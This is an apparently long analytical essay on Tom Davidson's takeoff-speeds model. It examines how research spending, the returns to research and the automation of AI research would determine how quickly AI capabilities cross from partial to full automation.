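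Even if research budgets start growing at 17% overnight, hardware progress speeds up only gradually, because of the lag in cumulative research. Let g be the growth rate of the cumulative total and a the growth rate of annual spending. Since g is this year's spending divided by the total, and the two grow at rates a and g,

dg/dt = g × (a − g).

At the start, g is 5%, so past research spending adds up to 20 years at the current level. With a at 17%, g rises by only 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6 percentage points a year. The table gives the equation's solution for later years and the growth of computation per dollar, which is 5.2 times g.

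| Years after wake-up | Annual research spending, as a multiple of the start | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 13.0% | 67% |
| 20 | 30 | 15.7% | 82% |

After eight years, annual spending has almost quadrupled, but hardware progress is only twice as fast. The 88% would arrive more than 20 years after wake-up, when the takeoff would already be over under almost any of Davidson's assumptions. The last rows also overstate hardware progress, because the Full Takeoff Model lowers the return to research as chips approach physical limits.

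The same equation implies that hardware progress slows before wake-up. Annual research spending used to grow at about 10% a year and now grows at 4% to 5%, so the growth rate of cumulative spending has been falling toward that level. Unless spending growth speeds up, computation per dollar will improve more slowly in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s.

Davidson's hardware forecast feels a little slow to him, because spending could jump all at once. If annual spending doubled overnight, cumulative research would immediately grow at 10% instead of 5%, a rate it would otherwise take about seven years to reach. But he isn't sure that researchers could use so much money productively, and it would help little if it mostly raised the salaries of the same engineers.

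The lag also depends on what counts as relevant research. Davidson counts all semiconductor research, which has a large accumulated total. Research on AI chips alone was a much smaller and younger field, with spending of perhaps a few billion dollars a year. New spending would increase its total faster, and for several years most of the gains might come from adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI. He concludes that the model may underestimate hardware progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term, when progress needs entirely new kinds of hardware. The crossing takes only a few years, so the short-term underestimate is the relevant error.

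### Software

Davidson expects less change in software, because spending on it was already growing fast. His main source is a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who used the number of people publishing machine learning papers as a proxy for research effort. Adjusted for salaries and inflation, effort from 2012 to 2020 grew at 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Davidson takes the lowest of these as the current rate and uses a slightly higher one, 25%, for the years after wake-up.

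Davidson gets his low return to software research, 1.25, by deliberately adjusting data from image recognition. The computation needed to reach a fixed score there halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew 52% a year. Like Cotra, he assumes that the algorithms that matter to a general AI improve at about half that pace. Researchers can test an idea against an image benchmark many times a day, but nobody can yet measure how much an idea reduces the computation needed to train a general AI, because none exists. However, some new algorithms save more computation in large runs than in small ones, so the image data could understate the progress that matters.

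Software also lags, but only slightly. Cumulative software effort equals only five years of effort at the current rate, so it is already growing at 20% a year. That growth rate has to rise to 25%, and it closes two thirds of the gap within five years.

### The crossing time from investment alone

The initial rates add up to 97% + 25% + 31% = 153% a year, and dividing 9.21 by 1.53 gives about six years. This is the simplest estimate of how long takeoff would last if AI did none of the research, but it ignores the limit on the share. At 75% a year, the share would grow about 90-fold in six years, while Davidson allows only a tenfold rise in his main calculation.

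With a tenfold limit, the share stops growing after about three years. From then on, growth comes from chip output, hardware and software, whose combined growth rate starts at 78%. If hardware progress stayed at 25%, the crossing would take almost nine years. With the gradual speed-up in the hardware table, it takes seven and a half. In that case, the growth of effective compute falls abruptly from about 165% to 90% when the share reaches its limit. Davidson rounds his own version of the calculation to eight years.

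It hardly matters here whether the share grows at 75% or 110% a year, because either rate completes the same tenfold rise well before the end of the crossing. How far the share can still rise matters much more. The crossing takes 9.6 years if the share can't rise at all, and less than six if it can rise a hundredfold.

The Full Takeoff Model treats investment more carefully and produces a longer time, about 12 years without automation. It adds a delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it. It also separates the chips made each year from the stock already in use, so faster production increases the total only gradually. Finally, it accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work as their numbers rise.

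Twelve years is slightly longer than the 11 years from Cotra's baseline. So once Davidson includes the delays, the extra spending after wake-up closes the gap no faster than steady growth at 84% would. His median takeoff forecast of about three years therefore depends heavily on AI doing part of the research, and on the chance that the gap is smaller than four orders of magnitude. In his best-guess scenario, automation cuts the 12 years to about five.

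### How the guesses compare with measured growth

Davidson's guesses date from 2022 and 2023, and his figure for software, growth of 31% a year, now looks much too low. Hadshar reports an Epoch AI estimate from December 2022 that the computation needed for a given result halves every 0.75 years. That is growth of 92% a year, about three times Davidson's figure. Cunningham and colleagues list two more recent estimates, 125% and 230%, which are about four and seven times Davidson's.

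At 92%, crossing the gap takes less than five years instead of seven and a half, and at 125% it takes less than four, even if AI does no research. This overstates the effect somewhat, because faster software progress probably also widens the gap. Davidson's comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 assumes that algorithms improved threefold between them. If they improved more, the two models were further apart in effective compute, which also makes the two further steps he uses to measure the gap larger.

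His figure for spending was also cautious by historical standards. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites 2023 data from Epoch AI showing that the computation used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010, while hardware performance improved 1.35-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 144% and 30%. Davidson's rates just after wake-up are 97% for spending and 25% for hardware, which add up to 122% for physical computation. He therefore forecast that training runs would grow more slowly after wake-up than they had, on average, in the decade before. Cotra's 56% was lower still.

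It was reasonable to expect a slowdown, given the engineering problems and the finite supply of chips. If the 4.2-fold trend continued while the world's total computation grew at about 50% a year (22% from more chips and 28% from better ones), the largest run's share would grow at 94% a year. That share could grow by three to four orders of magnitude from its 2022 level, so it would reach its limit between 2029 and 2032. After that, physical computation could keep growing at the old rate only if chip production expanded much faster than Davidson thought possible.

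Fast-growing training runs are also poor evidence that wake-up has happened, because they grew at least as fast in years when, by Davidson's account, the world was still undervaluing AI. Better evidence would be buyers taking every chip factories can make and total investment heading for trillions of dollars a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI laboratories depend largely on outside investment, which suggests a partial wake-up, because investors are paying for value they expect AI to create later. But Davidson's condition is much stronger. If AI could already automate work worth $3 trillion a year, investment of a few hundred billion would still be well short of a full wake-up.

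Wake-up is probably more gradual than the single switch in the Full Takeoff Model. If so, developers use up more of the room for larger training runs before AI can automate 20% of tasks. If they use up all of it, AI reaches the 20% mark sooner, but the crossing from there takes 9.6 years instead of 7.5.

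## How much progress each doubling of research effort buys

Davidson's crossing times depend on r, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. He uses 5.2 for the computation a dollar buys and 1.25 for software. The software figure is the weaker of the two estimates, but it becomes even more important once AI does the research, because it then determines whether progress on a fixed number of chips speeds up or fades.

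### The growth law behind r

Both figures come from a theory that economists call semi-endogenous growth. In this theory, research causes technological progress, but progress stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ideas are harder to find. Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

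growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, E is the research effort in a given year and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, the same effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as the technology becomes more efficient. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel.

When A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so the fall in A^(−β) must offset the rise in E^λ. This happens when

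growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

The ratio λ/β is r. If λ is 1, r is 1/β and the equation also leads to the rule S = C^r. Economists often write φ for 1 − β, which makes r equal to 1/(1 − φ) in this case.

Each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is 14% more with an r of 5.2 and 74% more with an r of 1.25. In 2020 Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of only 0.32 for the whole US economy. Epoch AI repeated their analysis and got 0.25, which would mean each doubling takes 16 times as much research as the last.

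Economists call it "stepping on toes" when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. In the equation, this makes λ less than 1. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers do only 41% more useful work in a year.

This correction doesn't change the long-run forecast, because we can infer only the ratio λ/β from steady past growth. Davidson writes r for 1/β alone and corrects for λ separately, but he points out that a lower λ then requires a higher r to fit the same history. The correction matters much more if effort changes suddenly. If AI increased the research workforce a hundredfold overnight, research would go a hundred times faster with λ at 1, but only ten times faster with λ at 0.5.

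### Estimates from past progress

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of cumulative research. For hardware, he measures research by inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductors. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these results.

| Chips and period | r | Growth of computation per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
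| All chips, 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| All chips, 1970 to 2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Slower growth in research explains part of the slowdown after 2008. If r had stayed at 7.1, progress would have fallen from 61% a year to about 38%. It fell to 23%, so the returns to research fell too. Davidson uses the figure for graphics chips because those chips matter most for AI.

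The software estimate starts from image recognition data, in which efficiency grew 52% a year. The data come from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown tracked how much computation it took to train a network to the level of AlexNet, a successful image classifier from 2012. That amount fell 44-fold by 2019. Davidson divides the 52% by 20%, the growth of research effort in computer vision, to get an r of about 2.5.

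Davidson then halves r to 1.25, partly because ideas are harder to test on a general AI, and partly because he suspects that the areas where people measure progress are improving faster than the rest. Both reasons are plausible, but neither implies a factor of two. He chose that factor mainly to stay consistent with Cotra. Without the halving, his model would predict AGI about three years earlier. His simulations vary r from 0.8 to 5.

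The research input is just as uncertain. Davidson thinks the growth rates based on counts of publishing authors look too high. The 20% figure is also for annual effort, while the formula needs cumulative effort, which probably grew more slowly. Both problems would mean the true r is higher than his estimate. But if he had used 42%, the growth rate of research on graphs, he would have got an r of 1.24 without any halving.

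### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI does all the software research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Doublings therefore get quicker if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. With Davidson's 1.25, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before.

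The same condition, r > 1, applies with stepping on toes if r means λ/β. If r means 1/β, as in Davidson's notation, the condition becomes r × λ > 1.

Whether r is above the threshold determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. In an example from Forethought, software first doubles in a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

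No technology can stay above the threshold forever. At the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, further research brings no improvement, so r is zero. Forethought sees no good reason why this limit should be only slightly above human ability, but nobody knows how quickly r would fall as technology approached it.

### Later estimates for software

Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The Stockfish project estimates how much each improvement adds to the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.1.

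For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of publishing authors. It started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated on that single rate. This method can't show whether the growth equation fits the field. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Field | r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling if AI did all the research, relative to the last |
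|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.61 |

The estimates are very uncertain in every field. For computer vision, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but none is significantly above 1. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate the most weight because the Stockfish data are the best.

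I also think a chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model. In addition, the research input in the Stockfish data consists of tests, which take computing time. The r estimated from that data therefore measures how much progress more experiments bring, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips can't increase the number of experiments they run as easily as the number of ideas they have.

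The measurements also don't match the derivation of the threshold, which assumes that better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, so that more copies fit on the same chips. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples the software needs. Forethought replies that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable AIs, which might help research more than extra copies would.

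In their 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate a higher r than Davidson used in 2023. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and cite a preliminary Epoch AI finding that r is at least as high for language models. They then raise r by up to a factor of two for gains that multiply with better training, such as fine-tuning and running the finished model faster. They think new capabilities could raise it by another factor of two, because efficiency measures miss them. Their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

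As a rough check, Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though they warn against relying on it.

The upper half of their range depends on the two extra factors, which are judgements rather than measurements. Their range for a world with a fixed supply of chips is lower, between 0.5 and 2. It includes values both above and below 1, so it doesn't settle the direction of the software feedback loop.

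An r below 1 for software wouldn't rule out explosive growth if AI also did the research on chips. Suppose software improves in proportion to C^r and chips in proportion to C^q, where C is cumulative research and grows at the same rate in both fields. If AI does all this research, the input to both fields is proportional to C^(r+q), and progress accelerates if r + q exceeds 1. Davidson's hardware figure of 5.2 would satisfy this condition by itself. But this loop would be much slower than a software-only loop, because people have to build factories and make the new chips.

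Davidson and colleagues extend this idea to a network in which research in one sector raises research productivity in others. When they fully automate software research and automate 5% of the other sectors in a simulation calibrated to AI trends, growth diverges within six years. Software returns slightly below 1 may therefore only delay an explosion until better chips or higher income can contribute.

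### How much of the progress comes from more computing power

All the estimates based on author counts credit researchers with the whole improvement in algorithms. But researchers also had far more computing power each year. Some of the improvement may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that work much better in large training runs.

Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input could lower r considerably. Suppose research input is a weighted combination of researchers, growing at 20% a year, and computing power, growing at 144% a year, as it has for the largest training runs since 2010. If computing has a weight of only 20%, the combined input grows at 45% a year, and the image recognition data give an r of 1.2 instead of 2.5. With equal weights, r is about 0.6. These weights are illustrative, but even a modest weight on computing would justify Davidson's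 halving.

Forethought gives some reasons for optimism about AI research with a fixed supply of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. But this only works for methods whose results at small scale are a good guide to their results at large scale.

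#### Methods that pay off at scale

The usual estimate of progress in language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

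Gundlach and colleagues first removed a small transformer's modern features one at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from older networks to transformers, gives a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other innovations they didn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

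They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2017 gives 77-fold. By contrast, undoing the main improvements researchers had made to transformers since 2017 hardly changed how performance scaled.

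Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with the Chinchilla model, that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

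At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers,
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule,
- 2.6-fold from innovations that help equally at every scale.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law.

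*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed a sevenfold improvement to the transformer, only about 20% of the gains, though Gundlach and colleagues quote a figure of 60-fold from the same study. The paper suggested that its estimate might be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more computation. It also found that progress did not clearly slow after 2017, which fits with the transformer being an important invention if its advantage kept growing as developers trained larger models.

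#### Objections to the scaling result

The 3,360-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so a small error in the slope would change the figure a lot. They concede that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs. If so, the transformer's advantage grows less with scale than they estimate.

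Other evidence on scaling is mixed. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that changing the architecture made little difference to how performance scales. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues.

The reconstruction also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may explain some of the gap. They also exclude reasoning models, which spend longer on each answer and may bring the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

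Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, include more of these gains. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α · (capability − difficulty)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues then estimate how quickly algorithmic efficiency has improved. Their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

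So the measured progress is probably real, and it may be faster than the 2024 estimate. But benchmark scores can't show how fast algorithms would have improved if developers' computing power had stayed the same. The image recognition data are a little better in this respect. They track the computing power needed to reach one fixed, fairly modest level of performance, so methods that help only in very large runs can't have inflated the 44-fold gain. Larger experiments could still have contributed to it.

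#### From returns to spending

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured algorithmic efficiency can grow even if developers invent nothing. In their example, a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much computation as the year before. Its algorithmic efficiency grows at 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary transformer.

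This changes how to count growth in the compute-centric framework, which adds the growth of physical computation to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. As continuous rates, 4.1-fold annual growth in computation is 141% a year, and the 63% gain over LSTMs is 49% a year. Those 49 percentage points come from spending on larger training runs and better chips, even though they look like a return to research. If training runs stopped growing, that 49% growth would stop immediately.

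The choice of reference also matters for Davidson's forecast. He measures effective compute in units of 2020 software, and language models already used transformers in 2020, so measuring against LSTMs overstates progress for his framework. The two later items in the reconstruction, the Chinchilla rule and the innovations that help at every scale, together give a 9.6-fold gain. Even if all of this gain came between 2017 and 2023, that would be only 38% a year. Davidson's 31% looks much less cautious next to this figure than next to the faster estimates, although the 38% excludes better data and reasoning.

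The table shows what each way of measuring progress would imply for r. Each value is the measured rate of progress divided by 36% a year, the growth rate of research effort in language processing from 2012 to 2020. That figure is rough and describes annual effort, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the values.

| Measure of progress in language models | Growth per year | Implied r |
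|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | 104% | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing training runs, 2012–2023 | 74% | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at a fixed 10^16 operations, 2012–2023 | 27% | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the fixed scale of 2023, 2017–2023 | at most 38% | about 1 |

The last row leaves out the transformer. If researchers had always had the computing power of 2023, they would have gained the transformer's full advantage as soon as they tried it at that scale. Progress at this fixed scale would then average 74% a year from 2012, the same as with growing training runs. So for a developer with a large, fixed supply of chips, scale-dependent methods make progress uneven, with long stretches near the threshold and an occasional large jump, but they don't necessarily make r low.

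Much in the returns-driven model therefore depends on how often AI researchers could find something as good as the transformer. Finding it may itself take a lot of computing power, because a method that is far better at large scale can look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small experiment. Researchers may have to do large training runs before they know which ideas are worth pursuing.

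## When AI's own contribution overtakes outside spending

To find the point at which AI's own work matters more than budgets, a model has to specify both the returns to research and how much of the research AI does. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats the second as a gradual move from World 1, where people do almost all the research, to World 2, where AI does all of it.

Let I be the research input in a given year, L the number of human researchers and C the effective compute that runs AI researchers. In World 1, I = L. In World 2, I = C. (Earlier formulas used C for cumulative research. That total is Q from here on, so S = Q^r.)

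In World 2, software research is fully automated, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson calls this acceleration a "software singularity" and the alternative a "software fizzle".

Davidson also estimates how fast World 2 would start. If 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He raises this a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time AI can do all the work, because ideas get harder to find. If developers train that AI with 10^32 operations over four months, they can then run about 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the same computing power, assuming each needs 10^16 operations a second. The first doubling would then take about two weeks, though Davidson says about a month. He doesn't trust the exact numbers, which leave out the time experiments take. But World 2 would still start faster than World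 1 unless the two-week figure is too short by a factor of 50 or more.

### The formula between the two worlds

Research consists of many tasks, and AI takes over a growing share of them, f, weighted by value. In the simplest version of the model, the inputs to all the tasks multiply together, so a tiny input to one task drags down the total. Apart from a constant, this gives

I = L^(1−f) · C^f.

The formula reduces to World 1 when f is 0 and to World 2 when f is 1. Writing g for a growth rate, and holding f fixed,

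g(I) = (1−f)·g(L) + f·g(C).

AI takes over a task once someone has done a training run large enough to produce an AI that can do the task, and there are enough chips to replace all the people doing it. The chip requirement rarely matters in software research, because so few people work in that field.

### Davidson's crossover points

Davidson compares AI's contribution, f·g(C), with the growth that rising human investment would produce by itself. He uses a rough figure of 100% a year for g(C). Human investment in software research grows at 25% a year, so AI contributes more than human investment once f passes 0.25.

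Chip design also needs laboratories and equipment, which AI can't replace. Davidson assigns them 30% of the work, so AI's term becomes 0.7·f·g(C). In chip production, their share is 50%.

| Activity | Growth from human investment | Largest share of the work AI could do | Crossover value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 25% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Chip design | 17% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Chip production | 22% | 50% | 0.45 |

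The last row is less direct than the others because Davidson doesn't model AI at work in chip factories. Instead, he assumes that automation speeds up spending on chips by as much as it speeds up the world economy. He considers this assumption conservative because firms would probably apply AI to chip production first.

His comparison is also slightly unfair to AI. As AI takes over tasks, people contribute only (1−f)·g(L), so the two terms are equal when

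f = g(L) / (g(L) + g(C)),

which is 0.2 for software. In a footnote, Davidson gives 0.2 as the result and says it is too low. He thinks about 0.35 is more realistic, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest.

All these values depend on the 100% rate. Davidson's own rates for the period just after wake-up add up to 153%, which would put the software crossover at 0.16.

### Purchased chips in AI's share

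A laboratory may still depend on investors after the crossover, because C includes purchased chips. If H is the physical compute used for research, then C = H × S and g(C) = g(H) + g(S). By Davidson's figures, better software accounts for 31 of the 100 percentage points of growth in C. At f = 0.25, AI adds 25 points to the growth of research input, and fewer than 8 of them come from better software. The rest come from more chips, better chips and a larger share of chips for research. A laboratory that stopped hiring and spent the money on computing power could pass the crossover and need its investors as much as before.

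To separate the loop from the purchases, suppose that everything grows at a steady rate. Cumulative research then grows as fast as annual research, so g(S) = r·g(I), and

g(S) = r·[(1−f)·g(L) + f·g(H) + f·g(S)].

Software growth appears on both sides because better software is itself a research input. Solving for it gives

g(S) = r·[(1−f)·g(L) + f·g(H)] / (1 − r·f).

This step goes beyond Davidson's calculation. The numerator contains what outsiders pay for, and the denominator contains the feedback loop. A 1% gain in software raises research input by f%, which improves software by a further r·f%, and so on. These gains add up to 1 + r·f + (r·f)² + … = 1/(1 − r·f) percent, so the loop's share of software growth is r·f.

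The table uses r = 1.25 and g(L) = 23%, which is Davidson's 25% growth in spending minus 2% for rising salaries. The 60% for g(H) is illustrative. It is somewhat higher than the 47% sum of his growth rates for chip output and chip quality because it assumes that research takes a growing share of the chips. The last column shows software growth four years after outsiders stop adding researchers and chips, with f unchanged.

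| Automated share f | Software growth per year | Doubling time | Share of growth from the loop | Growth four years after outside inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 2.4 years | 0% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 1.8 years | 13% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 1.2 years | 31% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 9 months | 50% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 138% | 6 months | 63% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 226% | 4 months | 75% | 80% |
| 0.8 | no steady rate | – | 100% | no slowdown |

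Davidson puts the crossover at f = 0.25, where the loop supplies less than a third of software growth. The loop supplies more than half above f = 0.4, but sustains itself only when r·f reaches 1, at f = 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the loop supplies most of the growth, yet all of that growth would eventually fade if the outside contribution stopped increasing.

Software growth would also fade quite quickly after a freeze, halving in 1/[(1−f)·g(L) + f·g(H)] years. That is 4.3 years if people do all the research but 2.4 years at f = 0.5, because purchased chips had been growing faster than staff. But growth at f = 0.5 starts so much higher that four years into the freeze it is still almost twice as fast as growth in World 1 with rising budgets.

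The loop supplies half the growth at f = 1/(2r) and sustains itself at f = 1/r. If r is 2.5, the value Davidson got before he halved it, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4. If r is 0.83, Epoch AI's estimate from computer chess, the loop supplies half the growth at f = 0.6 but never sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips.

### Gains from automating more tasks

The formula holds f fixed, so it includes only one of the two loops in the *Takeoff speeds report*. In that loop, better software lets developers run more AIs on tasks they have already automated. In the other loop, better software makes the largest training run more effective, so the resulting AI can automate more tasks.

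This second loop can be very strong. Suppose AI does a thousand times as much work on each automated task as people do on each of theirs. Automating another 10% of tasks then multiplies research input by 1000^0.1, or about two. If f rises by 10 percentage points a year, this effect alone adds 69 points to the growth of research input, three times as much as hiring does in World 1. Progress can therefore accelerate while f is still well below 0.8, as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks.

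The steady-growth assumption also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it ignores the lag in cumulative research. If f jumped from 0 to 0.5 and AI brought no immediate gain in research input, software would be growing at only 52% after two years and 80% after four. Growth would take more than a decade to approach the 138% in the table.

Outside money also affects how fast f rises, because f depends on the largest training run. In Davidson's best guess, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 10^32 operations with 2020 software, and all of them after a run of 10^36. Developers can avoid some of this expense by running a smaller AI for longer on each task. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved performance as much as using a model 30 times larger. He thinks such methods could make the training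 run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and including them makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

### Tasks that cannot replace one another

The multiplication formula understates bottlenecks. In practice, a team that can't decide what to test gets little use from an unlimited supply of code. Yet with f at 0.5, the formula gives ten times more research for a hundred times more AI labour, and a thousand times more research for a million times more, even though people still do half the tasks.

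The Full Takeoff Model therefore uses a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let x_L be the amount of human work on each human task, L/(1−f), and x_C the amount of AI work on each automated task, C/f. Then

I = [(1−f)·x_L^ρ + f·x_C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes the multiplication formula. When ρ is negative, the scarce tasks limit the total. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, at which even unlimited AI can't raise I above L/(1−f)³.

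By this formula, automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. Output doubles if people move to the remaining tasks and AI only keeps up with them, and it rises at most eightfold if AI is unlimited. The range is 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks and 4 to 64 when it does 75%.

A bottleneck this strong moves the thresholds a long way. A 1% increase in C now raises research input by s%, where

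s = f·x_C^ρ / [f·x_C^ρ + (1−f)·x_L^ρ].

If AI and people do equal amounts per task, s equals f and nothing changes. If AI does 100 times as much per task, s is only 0.09 when AI does half the tasks. The software crossover then moves from f = 0.25 to 0.77, and the self-sustaining point from 0.8 to 0.98. Davidson's preferred 0.35 fits an AI that does about three times as much per task as people, so it is reasonable while AI labour is fairly scarce but probably too low once developers can run millions of AI researchers.

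The same bottleneck makes each newly automated task more valuable, because automating it frees people for the tasks that remain. With unlimited AI, going from 50% to 60% automation almost doubles research input, and going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by eight. So research can still speed up a great deal, mainly because AI takes over more tasks and only a little because there are more copies of it.

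This makes training budgets more important. At Davidson's post-wake-up rate of 153% a year, effective compute in the largest run grows by two thirds of an order of magnitude a year. If tasks are evenly spaced between 10^32 and 10^36 operations, f rises by about 13 percentage points a year. With unlimited AI and half the tasks automated, that raises research input at 80% a year, far above the 23% from hiring. But nearly two thirds of the 153% comes from growth in spending on the run. By this calculation, AI could supply most of the growth in research while investors still largely determined the rate of that growth.

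### Computing power for experiments

Software researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can't do this part of the job by thinking harder. The Full Takeoff Model treats computing power for experiments the way it treats equipment in chip design, as a fixed share of the work. If that share is e, the multiplication formula gives a stricter condition for self-sustaining growth on a fixed stock of chips:

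r·(1−e)·f > 1.

With r at 1.25, the condition fails even under full automation if e is 0.2 or more.

The CES version limits growth more, because research input has a ceiling however good the AI is. With ρ at −0.5, the ceiling is 1/e² times the starting level, where e is experiments' share of research. Unlimited AI labour therefore multiplies research input by at most 100 if that share is 10%, and by at most about 11 if it is 30%. Growth can't accelerate forever under such a ceiling, whatever the value of r.

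A burst of progress could still come first. By Davidson's figures, past software research amounts to about five years of current effort. At 100 times current effort, software would become about 45 times more efficient in the first year, and its efficiency would slightly more than double in the second. At 11 times current effort, the gains would be about fourfold and then twofold. After the burst, progress would again depend on how many chips people bought. Research could therefore be investment-driven even with no human researchers.

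The case against a tight bottleneck is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Besides the savings from small models and more efficient algorithms, a large population of fast AI researchers could design each test carefully and stop failing runs early. Davidson names experiments and months-long training runs as possible obstacles, but he thinks software progress on existing chips will more likely than not accelerate once AI can do every cognitive task. Even with these obstacles, he expects AI to go from that point to far beyond human ability in less than a year.

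The opposing argument applies if researchers have to test ideas near the frontier of scale. A better algorithm then doesn't let them run more tests, because it enlarges the frontier model by the same factor. The number of tests depends instead on how much computing power is available for research relative to the largest training run.

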